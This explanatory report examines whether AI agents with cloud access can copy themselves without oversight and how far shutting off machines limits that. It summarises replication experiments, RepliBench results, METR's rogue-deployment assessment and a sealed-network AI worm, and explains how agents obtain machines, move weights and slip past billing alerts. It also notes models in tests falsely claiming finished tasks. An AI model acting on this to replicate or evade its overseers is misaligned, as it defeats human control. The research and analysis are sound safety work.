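# Can an AI with access to virtual machines copy itself without oversight, and how far does shutting off machines limit the risk?

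## What a copy of an AI is, and what an off-switch is

In autonomous replication, an AI system makes working copies of itself without human help, and those copies can do the same. Pan, Dai and colleagues trace the idea of a self-reproducing machine to the mathematician John von Neumann in the late 1940s (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). It became a practical concern in the 2020s, when companies began to connect language models to tools for writing programs and managing computers. Language models are AI systems that learn to produce text from large amounts of it. A system that can manage computers can in principle set up another computer to run a copy of itself. The fear is that such copies could spread beyond anyone's ability to stop them. The usual reply is that AI runs on machines whose owners can switch them off.

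How good that reply is depends on what a copy consists of and where its parts sit.

### The parts of an agent

A small software company might use a coding agent, an AI system that writes, tests and repairs programs with little human oversight of each step. The company might give the agent a login to its cloud account so that the agent can try out code on a fresh machine instead of on the developers' laptops.

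The core of the agent is a model, and a model is identified by its weights, which are stored in a file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as numbers, learned in training, that represent the strength of the connections in the model's network. The 32 models that Pan and colleagues tested ranged from under two billion weights to 123 billion. Weights usually stay fixed after training. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts them as part of the model, but not the standing instructions that a company puts in front of it, which are input. Because the weights are a file, a model can be copied without loss, and anyone with the file and a large enough machine can run it.

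Running a model to produce output is called inference. It needs enough memory to hold the weights and enough processing power to use them, which for larger models means specialised chips. Weights on a disk do nothing until a person or program starts inference.

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops, with no memory between calls, according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models. A harness, also called scaffolding, turns the model into an agent. It is ordinary software that passes text to the model, carries out the commands in the model's output, feeds back the results and repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. The same model can behave very differently in another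 harness.

The harness and the model can run on different machines. In the example, the harness runs on the software company's computers and sends each request over the internet to the firm that owns the model. That firm runs the model in its own data centres and sends text back. Neither the software company nor the agent ever holds the weights.

A cloud account lets its holder rent virtual machines (VMs), which are software-defined computers on shared hardware. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instances*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, describes a VM as a virtual server that the customer controls from launch until deletion. A beginner who follows AWS's *Tutorial 1* needs about ten minutes to launch one and delete it again. The US standards agency NIST defines cloud computing partly by the customer's ability to obtain server time automatically, "without requiring human interaction with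 each service provider". An agent with a working login can therefore order machines much as an employee can. But people opened the account and pay for it, and according to AWS's *Launch an Amazon EC2 instance*, the charges continue for as long as the machine runs, even if it sits idle.

The company could also do without the outside model owner by using an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run on a rented VM or on hardware in the office. The owner of a closed model can release its weights later, but nobody can undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the risk.

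### Three things that people call a copy

Suppose the coding agent now starts a second agent. That description fits three quite different events.

An AI agent may open another session with the same provider. The new session has its own task and conversation, but it runs on the same service and under the same account, so nothing exists outside the systems the first agent already ran on. This is routine, and Hugging Face lists "sub-agents", which an agent calls to handle part of a job, among the field's standard terms.

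A dependent copy is a new agent whose harness runs on another machine while a model hosted elsewhere does the inference. The coding agent could make one by putting its harness on a new VM with access to the same model provider. This copy keeps running if somebody shuts down the first agent's machine, but it needs a response from the model provider at every step. Pan and colleagues chose open-weight models for their experiments mainly because, if OpenAI shut down the server behind one of its closed models, the original agent and its replica would both stop.

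A self-contained copy has its own weights and runs its own inference. Pan and colleagues' working definition of self-replication requires such a copy, running separately from the original and with the same functions. The copy must survive if the original stops, and its functions must include the ability to replicate again. Because the copy must be running and responding to requests, a file on a disk does not qualify. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts that must be copied: the prompts, the weights and the harness.

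Which of these the coding agent can make depends on its model. If the model is closed, the agent has no access to its own weights and would have to steal them from the model's owner before it could make a self-contained copy. It could still install somebody else's open-weight model on a new machine. Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT models do this because those models could not transfer their own weights. The result is a self-contained agent that may cause trouble, but it is not a copy of the agent that set it up. An agent that already runs on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, because they are public.

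| What the agent starts | Where the harness runs | Where the weights are | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another session | On the same service as before | With the model provider | The account holder or the model provider |
| A dependent copy | On another machine | With the model provider | Whoever controls that machine, or the model provider |
| A self-contained copy | On another machine | With the copy | Whoever controls that machine, its network or its power |

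The last column shows why the three should be kept separate. A model provider can stop all dependent copies of its model, wherever they run, by refusing to serve them, provided that it can tell their requests from those of ordinary customers. It can't stop a self-contained copy this way. If that copy runs on a VM in the software company's own account, the company can stop it by deleting the VM. If it runs on a stranger's computer, neither the company nor the model's developer can stop it directly, and they may not know whom to contact. Having many copies makes this harder because, as Air and colleagues note, nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, and somebody has to disable every copy.

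### What an off-switch is

The phrase "the off-switch" suggests one button. It is better understood as any means by which someone with authority stops the computation, and in the example at least five parties hold one:

- A developer at the software company can end the process, that is, the running program.
- The administrator of the company's cloud account can delete the VM.
- The cloud provider can suspend the account, and with it every machine that the account pays for.
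- The model provider can refuse inference.
- The operator of the data centre can cut the power, which also stops the work of every other customer on the same hardware.

These people work for different organisations and know different things. The developer may know exactly what the agent was doing but have no authority over the account, while the data-centre operator controls the electricity but probably doesn't know that an agent exists. An off-switch stops computation but does not necessarily erase anything. Weights can survive on a disk after the process has ended, and whoever has the disk can run them again.

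No single switch turns off every machine. Removing unwanted software from many machines with different owners takes a coordinated effort, called a takedown, in which people have to find the machines and the owners have to cooperate. Bengio and colleagues count the ability to halt a system that acts in unwanted ways as part of control. They reserve the term "loss of control scenario" for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". By that standard, a single unwanted copy on a known VM is a nuisance, but copies on five hundred machines with unknown owners could be a loss of control scenario.

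### Unsupervised copies, and the difference between can and does

An off-switch is useful only to someone who knows there is something to switch off. A copy runs unsupervised if nobody responsible knows it is running, or if people know but nobody reviews what it does. In the software company, the coding agent might leave another agent working on a test VM that no employee remembers, and the monthly invoice could be the first sign of it. Or a manager might approve ten extra agents for the weekend and never read their logs. The company can find the forgotten VM with an inventory, but reading the logs takes staff time, which is often harder to find.

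The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which is close to the first sense. The manager's ten agents would not count, because somebody approved them, even if nobody watched them. METR judged that agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without public notice, so the assessment covers what they were willing to show.

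Research on self-replication needs to distinguish capability, which is whether a model can copy itself if it tries, from propensity, which is whether it tries. Air and colleagues make this distinction and state that they measured only capability. They instructed agents to replicate and counted how often a working replica resulted. Their published success rates exclude runs in which the agent refused, which is right for a measure of capability because a refusal does not show whether the agent could have succeeded. A high score on such a test is not evidence that a model would copy itself unasked, and a model that has never tried to copy itself may still be able to.

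A model with no propensity to copy itself could also pose a risk. Air and colleagues consider two threats, one in which an AI replicates on its own initiative and one in which a person deliberately sets it spreading. In the second case, the model only has to be capable and compliant, because the person supplies the motive.

### Where the concern came from

The term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a study by ARC Evals (now METR). It means an AI's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges in the real world. ARC Evals developed tests meant to give early warning of dangerous capabilities, and it presented this study as a pilot for the kind of evaluation it thought safe AI development would require.

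The researchers built four agents. Like the coding agent above, each combined a harness and a VM with a language model reached over the internet, so none could have made a self-contained copy of itself. The researchers gave the agents twelve tasks, including two close to the kinds of copying already described: setting up GPT-J, an early open-weight model, and creating a new language-model agent. The agents completed only the easiest of the tasks and made some progress on harder ones. The researchers tested whether the agents could do the tasks, not whether they were inclined to, and did not take the poor results as reassurance about the next generation of models.

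Its design has a weakness that Pan and colleagues later pointed out in replication tests of this type. Installing another model or writing a new agent is easier than copying oneself, and the result cannot go on to replicate. Success at these tasks would therefore have made the danger look greater than it was. Failure was more informative, because an agent that cannot install a small public model is unlikely to manage the whole sequence.

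The 2023 result no longer describes what agents can do. Later experiments, including those by Pan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues, produced complete replications. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic found the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models capable of the whole process in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Anthropic also warned that cheap and freely available models might be months away from spreading on their own, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026).

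As AI systems became better at copying themselves, Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed the rules that had singled out this ability. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. Safety now depends more on the belief that someone can always switch the machines off.

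Two questions remain. The first is whether an AI with access to virtual machines can make a copy that nobody supervises. This takes a second machine, a way to move the model there and run it, and either an instruction or an inclination to try. The second is how far shutting off machines limits the risk. The question about copying has to come first, because the kind of copy an agent can make and where it ends up determine who can shut it off. We need to know that to judge what a shutdown achieves, including on machines that nobody responsible controls and against people who have prepared for it.

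## Obtaining a second machine

A copy needs a machine to run on, and an agent can get one in three ways. It can use delegated computing power, if its owner has already given it permission to create VMs. It can buy computing power by opening an account and paying. Or it can seize computing power by taking over a machine or an account that belongs to someone else. These methods differ greatly in difficulty and in how likely it is that whoever can shut the machine off knows there is a reason to.

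How much computing power the agent needs depends on the kind of copy. A dependent copy only needs somewhere to run its harness, and a server that rents for a few dollars a month is enough. A self-contained copy needs a machine that can hold the weights and run inference. In one experiment by Air and colleagues, a single data-centre chip was enough to run a model with 27 billion weights.

### Delegated power

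The coding agent in the software company can order a VM with its existing login, without deceiving anyone or breaking into anything. The login's permissions determine whether the agent can get a second machine, how large it can be and how many more the agent can order.

Those permissions are sometimes very wide. In May 2026, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), an operator gave an agent full access to an AWS account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent created five machines with 48 virtual processors each, along with supporting services, then repeatedly ran its own setup instructions, which duplicated all of it. The operator found out a day later from a card charge of $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. People who followed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have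 done the scan.

The agent overspent on the task it had, and nothing in the story suggests that it was trying to copy itself. But an agent that was trying to do so could have ordered machines in the same way, with the same permissions and the same one-day head start.

The delay occurred because AWS's cost data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget limits act on the same late data. The activity log records a new machine within minutes, but that helps only if somebody has set an alert for new machines. The size of the bill also made this case unusually easy to notice. A company that spends thousands of dollars a month could take a long time to question an extra $5 server on its invoice.

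An administrator can narrow an agent's permissions. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, points out that an agent can do less damage if it can launch only small machines. This limit would rule out a self-contained copy of a large model but would do little against a dependent copy, which fits on a small machine.

Delegated power matters most inside the AI companies, where agents do much of the engineering and work close to large amounts of computing power. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), such agents could, in February and March 2026, complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. Ordering a machine and getting software to run on it is easy to check, because the agent can see whether the software runs. Keeping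 the machine hidden from people who are looking for it depends on the skills at which the agents were weaker.

METR similarly concluded that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits apply only once the company has begun to investigate, so they are less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody has a reason to look for.

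### Bought power

An agent without a login has to become a customer, which requires an account, a way to pay and a credential that lets the agent issue commands, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications. Until recently, a person had to arrange all of these. On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare and the payment company Stripe introduced a system that lets an agent do most of this on a user's behalf. The agent can create the account, start a paid subscription, register a domain name and put an application online without anyone filling in a form.

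The user must still have signed in to Stripe, which vouches for their identity, and must accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe gives the provider a payment token, so the agent never handles the card number. By default, Stripe lets the agent spend at most $100 a month with each provider. That limit would have prevented most of the DN42 bill, but $100 would still cover twenty servers at $5 each, and an agent that can buy from several providers can spend more in total.

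This arrangement is closer to a person delegating purchases with a spending limit than to an agent buying for itself. A known person is responsible for the account and gets the bill, and Stripe and Cloudflare can each cut off the agent's access. An agent without such a person has to find money itself, and it may also have to pass an identity check meant to establish which human being the customer is. In the 2025 tests described below, that check was the only obstacle that no model got past.

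### Seized power

Taking over someone else's machine requires hacking skill but not money or identity papers. By 2026 some models had enough skill to succeed in tests. The best model that Air and colleagues tested broke into a server and got a working open-weight model running there in 81% of its attempts. Each of those servers had a security flaw for the agent to find, and many real machines are better defended. But an agent that spreads this way can skip those and look for more vulnerable ones.

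An agent can also seize an account instead of a machine. InfoQ reports that human attackers stole a three-person agency's AWS access keys and ran up a $14,000 charge in a single day. The agency's bill was normally $10 to $15 a month. The attackers used the keys to run Anthropic's Claude models through AWS.

The attackers in this theft did not need to create any machines. Thieves who use stolen cloud keys to mine cryptocurrency have to set up VMs and keep them running unnoticed before they earn anything. Keys to a language model supply inference immediately, and inference is the expensive part of running a dependent copy. With one small firm's stolen keys and a cheap server, an agent could have run such a copy until someone checked the bill. The model provider could still have shut it off, but the requests would have appeared to come from a paying customer.

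When an AI hijacks a machine or account, the owner has the right to shut it down but may not know that an agent is using it. Someone who delegates power to an agent at least knows that it exists.

### What RepliBench tested

The most detailed public evidence on how well models manage these steps comes from *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced AI. *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, which engineers use to work out which smaller failures must combine to cause a large one. It starts from the outcome, an AI that replicates on the open internet, and repeatedly breaks down what that would require until the skills are small enough to test.

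The result has four domains and 20 families of tasks. The researchers' summary gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another. All the tests ran in a sealed environment that simulated payment firms, cloud providers and other outside services where possible.

| Domain | One of its tasks | How the models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures of varying strength | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
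| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a simulated AWS account | Did well on cloud providers' websites and with cryptocurrency payments, but failed the identity check |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on another machine, which must then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for managing a network of machines | Struggled to set up lasting deployments |

The "obtaining resources" domain covers getting money and renting a machine, while the "replicating onto compute" domain covers getting a copy to work on it. In 2025, models were usually good at renting machines but poor at getting a copy to work on them.

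The researchers tested seven leading models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries on average has about a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9^10), so its pass@10 is about 65%. An agent that succeeds only about once in fifteen tries still has a pass@10 of 50%. Pass@10 is a sensible way to look for danger, because an agent that can retry without penalty has to succeed only once, but it is a poor guide to how reliable any single attempt would be.

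The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when tested on the hardest version of each. The strong results came from tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, choosing a machine of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. Models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. Every model failed the identity check, which imitated the "know your customer" procedure of financial firms. The AI Security Institute inferred that an AI would have serious trouble using the ordinary financial system without a human accomplice. But it also expected later models to do substantially better on the check, so the failure offers little reassurance.

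The scores may understate the models' ability, because models may have declined some tasks they could have completed. Models sometimes reported that they had finished a task on which they had taken no action, or stopped early despite instructions to continue. Some refused to go on after noticing that the environment was simulated, and some skipped parts of a task that looked ethically dubious.

### How fast the scores rose

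The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%. The researchers generally ran each task ten times per model. These figures are success rates on only 11 evaluations, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier count of 15 families out of 20.

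Results for the five top-scoring models from the third quarter of 2025 were still stronger for obtaining money and machines than for getting a copy to run on a new machine and keeping access to it. The AI Security Institute thought that the models of that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

That judgement covered only models released by October 2025. The same report estimated that closed models led open-weight models by four to eight months. If that lead held for replication skills too, open-weight models would have matched the closed models' summer 2025 scores by about the spring of 2026. Agents built on open-weight models don't need to steal their own weights, which are public, so the RepliBench domain that tests obtaining weights does not apply to them.

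### From separate tasks to a whole replication

Even a perfect score on RepliBench would not show that a model could copy itself successfully, or that it would try to do so unprompted, according to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tasks are simplified, and the models attempt them separately.

Part of the difference arises because an agent must succeed at every step to replicate. If replication took five steps and an agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. At 90% per step, it would complete them in 59%. An agent can therefore do moderately well on each step and still fail nearly every full attempt, but improving each step by half can make full replication more than seven times as likely.

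The calculation assumes that each step gets one try and that the steps do not affect one another, but neither assumption holds in real attempts. An agent whose software fails to install on its own VM can try again, which makes the whole sequence more likely to succeed than the calculation suggests. Other failures may rule out a second attempt. A rejected identity document may get an account closed, and a clumsy break-in may alert the machine's owner. For steps like these, a pass@10 score overstates the chance of success. Scores on isolated tasks also do not measure whether an AI could complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected, which the AI Security Institute notes it would have to do in the real world.

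In practice, models have trouble completing sequences of steps. Reuters reports that in Anthropic's October 2026 tests, models with fewer than 30 billion weights struggled to complete the entire replication process. Measuring how often the steps succeed together requires end-to-end experiments.

RepliBench was meant to support the opposite inference, that a model which can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate. This is more useful for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and it is sound as long as every task is necessary. The AI Security Institute makes the claim only for the route to replication in its fault tree, where the AI has to extract its own weights, find its own money or computing power and avoid being brought back under human control.

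The coding agent in the software company could copy itself in fewer steps. If it runs on an open-weight model, it doesn't need to steal the weights. It doesn't need money, because the company pays for the account, and it won't face an identity check, because an employee handled that when the account was opened. Even a model that failed the hardest tasks in two of the four domains could start a copy from the company's account. It would only have to get a working model onto the new machine and keep it running, and keeping it running is difficult mainly when somebody is trying to stop it.

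## Moving a model to another machine and running it there

Suppose the coding agent now has its second VM. A newly rented machine comes with little more than an operating system. To set up a self-contained copy of itself there, the agent has to transfer or install the weights, the inference software, the harness, and the new agent's instructions. Then it has to start the system with settings that suit the new machine.

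Pan and colleagues divide the process into four steps: getting access to the target, transferring the files, starting the model so that it answers requests, and starting the harness that sends those requests. All four must succeed, because transferring the files alone does not count as making a copy.

The new machine needs disk space for the weights. It also needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computation in inference, with enough memory to hold the weights while the model runs. The $5 server that would be enough for a dependent copy has no accelerator. According to Air and colleagues, one suitable accelerator rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a pair of more powerful ones for $5 to $8. Stripe's default limit of $100 a month with each provider would pay for two to four days on the cheapest of these machines. If the coding agent left one such machine running in the software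 company's account, the monthly bill would rise by roughly $700 to $1,400. A small firm would probably query that increase, but a large one might not.

### The size of a model

A weights file's size is roughly the number of weights times the number of bytes each one takes up. The largest model whose weights Air and colleagues' agents copied, Qwen3.5-122B from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion weights and takes up about 119 gigabytes (GB), or roughly one byte per weight. Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so 119 GB is 952 gigabits. A connection of 1 gigabit per second, running at full speed, can transfer that in about 16 minutes. Two accelerators with 80 GB of memory each can hold the weights, with about 41 GB left for the text the model is working on.

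AI companies generally do not publish the size of their largest models, so the figure of 5 trillion weights for the closed model in the last row of this table is an assumption.

| Model | Weights | Size at about one byte per weight | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | 80 GB accelerators needed to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 |
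| Assumed large closed model | 5 trillion | 5,000 GB | 11 hours | 63 |

At two bytes per weight, the sizes and times would double. The times are minimums and cover only the transfer. A whole replication took the agents in Air and colleagues' study 30 to 60 minutes, because they also had to install software and get it working.

For the assumed large model, getting the hardware is a bigger obstacle than the transfer, which would take a little over an hour on a connection ten times as fast. At the prices Air and colleagues give for the more powerful chips, 63 accelerators would cost about $160 to $250 an hour, and they need very fast links between them to work as one machine. In practice that means a data centre, whose operator bills the customer and can cut them off. A very large model could therefore run in far fewer places than one that fits on a single accelerator, which could eventually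 run even on household devices.

### Copying to a machine that the agent can already use

The coding agent in the software company doesn't have to break into its new VM, because it gets one through the company's account. Pan and colleagues tested a similar situation in early 2025. They combined one harness with 32 open-weight models, gave each system access to a target device, and told it to replicate itself without explaining how. The target had only basic software, so the system had to work out what was missing and install it.

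Each system had ten attempts, with a time limit that depended on its size (two hours for models with more than 70 billion weights). Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves at least once, which is enough to show that they can do it. The success rate tended to rise with size, from one attempt in ten for a model with 14 billion weights to seven in ten for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

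Most systems began by searching the machine to learn what they consisted of, then made a plan and revised it when they ran into problems. Some closed other programs that were in the way. Pan and colleagues also tested harder targets, with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space, and saw successful copies there too.

These results surprised people partly because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested their own models on separate replication tasks and reported that the models could do only a few of the important ones. On many public scoreboards, those models ranked above the ones Pan and colleagues tested. The most likely explanation for the different results is that the harnesses and tasks differed. No model below a certain score on LiveBench, a public test of general ability, copied itself, which suggests that the skill comes with general competence and doesn't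 require special training.

The experiment was still easy because the target was a sealed-off software environment on the same kind of lab server, and nobody was trying to prevent the copying. It is therefore poor evidence about whether a model could spread across the internet, but the conditions are fairly realistic for an agent with a company login and permission to rent accelerators.

### Breaking in first

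Air and colleagues at the security research lab Palisade Research tested whether an agent could also get into the target by itself. In most of their runs, one server held two separate software environments. The first contained the agent and a set of model weights, and the second contained a small web application with a single, deliberately simple security flaw. The researchers instructed the agent once, at the start, to break into the second environment and set up a working copy of a model and harness there. Nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests.

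The agents that ran on Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and installed those of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model behind the agent | Weights it copied | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
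| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Some models refused often. GPT-5.4 declined in 46 of 82 runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124, while Opus 4.6 declined in 4 of 40. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15% and Opus 4.6's from 81% to 72%.

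The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* opens with the rise from 6% to 81%, which is in how well Claude models install another developer's model. Air and colleagues included these runs to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable as Claude. That seems reasonable, but an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4.6 might be much bigger than Qwen3.5-122B. If so, there would be more data to move, and the receiving machine would have to be larger.

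But newer models are getting better at this without getting bigger. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31 runs. Qwen3.6-27B did better than Qwen3.5-122B with less than a quarter of the weights, though it still failed two times out of three. The samples are small enough that the gap between these two models could be luck, but the smaller one at least kept up.

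### Where the attempts failed

Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy of the model in only 9 of 47 runs (19%), although at least half of the runs that reached each stage completed it. It gained full control of the target in 30 runs (64%). In 15 of those 30 (50%), it then started a second agent to do the copying. Twelve of these 15 agents (80%) found the model's files, and nine of those 12 (75%) transferred the weights. All nine then had a working model.

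The researchers split the work between two agents because a single long session would have exceeded the amount of text the model can handle at once. Of the 30 runs that took control of the target, half failed at the handover. If all 30 had got past it and the later failure rate had stayed the same, there would have been 18 working copies instead of nine. The 19% therefore partly reflects how the researchers arranged the work. Air and colleagues say that failures after the handover typically came from exceeding the text limit or timing out, not from a lack of ability in the model.

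By contrast, the Claude models had little trouble breaking into these simple targets, but the first two struggled to move the model and run it. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it moved the weights in only eight and ended with two working copies. Opus 4.5 also took control every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but then usually failed to get the model running properly. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs, moved the weights in all 35 and had a working model in 29. All the improvement over those nine months came in moving the model and running it, which was among the weakest areas in the AI Security Institute's tests in 2025.

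The coding agent doesn't need to break in, so the most relevant figure is how often an agent made a working copy once it controlled the target. Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 cases, Qwen3.6-27B in 16 of 28 and Qwen3.5-122B in 9 of 30.

### From one copy to the next

Autonomous replication also requires that the copy can make further copies. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines that Qwen3.5-122B had taken over and started new runs from them, against targets with different flaws. The copies produced a working copy of their own in 10 of 114 runs, and those second-generation copies did so in 6 of 94. Both rates are lower than the original 19%, but the copies were no worse at hacking. They gained control of the new targets more than 90% of the time, and most of their attempts failed later, during copying.

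In those runs, the researchers' software launched the agent at each new step. When the agents had to launch their successors themselves, Qwen3.5-122B completed the process in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

Air and colleagues then tried it over long distances. They rented four VMs, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on the Canadian machine. The agent broke into the American VM, copied itself there and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish VM, and the Finnish copy did the same to the Indian one. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. The researchers stopped the experiment at that point, with the last copy working.

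One completed chain shows that this can happen but not how often. If each step worked one time in three, as in Qwen3.6-27B's earlier runs, about one chain in 27 would get through three steps. An agent that can retry, or attack several machines at once, would succeed more often.

Air and colleagues had rented the four machines from three cloud providers and could have deleted them at any time. If the machines had belonged to four strangers, stopping the chain would have required a takedown, while the newest copy was about an hour away from making another.

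### A worm in a simulated company

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks relied on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate way into each machine it meets. They kept the worm inside a sealed virtual network and withheld important parts of its design.

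The network imitated a company's and had 33 machines, made up of servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each, without intervening. On average, it correctly identified a flaw on 31.3 machines per run, took control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies in each run averaged about five generations.

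Most of these were not self-contained copies. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having an accelerator, and a copy on any other machine had to send its requests elsewhere. That makes it a dependent copy, but in Guan and colleagues' design it depends on a model running on another hijacked machine rather than on Anthropic or OpenAI, so no company could stop the worm by refusing inference. If someone switched off one of the machines running the model, the copies that depended on it could send their requests to another.

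The main runs did not fully test this arrangement, because the worm never had to install the model itself. The team was short of accelerators, so a shared pool served the model to every copy. In a separate test with real accelerators attached, the worm completed the installation in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say that the shared pool should not have helped the worm get further, but may have made it spread faster than a real worm would.

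In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the success rates for finding a flaw, exploiting it and copying the worm to get about 37% for a complete attempt. The worm could try again, and if every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of five would succeed about 90% of the time. Yet after a week, an average of nearly 13 machines still had no copy. Some machines were evidently much harder to infect than others, and repeated attempts did not always help.

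The 88% rate for the last of those stages also depended a good deal on human help. The agent kept making mistakes when it tried to install itself unaided, so the researchers wrote software to handle the routine parts and left the model to deal with whatever went wrong. Anyone building such a worm would need either similar expertise or a more capable model.

The worm also spread more slowly than traditional worms. On the project's website, Guan and colleagues say that it took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. The slow spread gives defenders more time, although the researchers expect that advantage to shrink as inference gets faster.

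### How much the easy conditions matter

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026), warned that success in a laboratory is not the same as success in real operations. Guan and colleagues' network made it easier for the worm to spread. Every machine had at least one flaw the worm could exploit, and there was no antivirus software, no active firewall and nobody monitoring the network. Any machine could reach any other, and the researchers say that even basic barriers between parts of the network would have substantially limited the spread. They deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding.

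They answer that these conditions limit how mature the prototype is but don't rule out this kind of threat. I think that is right, but modest. The experiment shows that the parts work together, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how far the worm would get in a company that was defending itself.

Air and colleagues also acknowledge that their targets had none of the protective layers a real system would normally have, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They argue that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other researchers are already documenting rapid progress in hacking.

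Some of that evidence comes from Fudan University in Shanghai, where Pan and colleagues also work. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tested 19 models against 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a real, publicly known flaw alongside one or three programs with no known flaws. The agents received no information about a server except its network address. They broke in 10.7% to 69.3% of the time, depending on the model.

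The best of those results is well below the Claude models' near-perfect record against Palisade's targets, though the harnesses differed as well as the servers. A model that broke in 69% of the time and then copied itself as reliably as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen would succeed in about 57% of attempts. This estimate is rough because Luo and colleagues did not test copying, so it combines two experiments. It suggests that somewhat harder targets would reduce the success rate without bringing it near zero, but it does not extend to well-defended targets. Luo and colleagues point out that real networks often have decoys and active defences.

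Large worm outbreaks have depended on a rare kind of flaw in very widely used software, one that gives the attacker extensive control and needs no mistake by the user. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the research organisation GovAI, examined worms that destroy data. The two that caused worldwide damage in 2017 both relied on such a flaw. The experts and forecasters surveyed for the report broadly agreed that developing this kind of attack is much harder than the rest of the work, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

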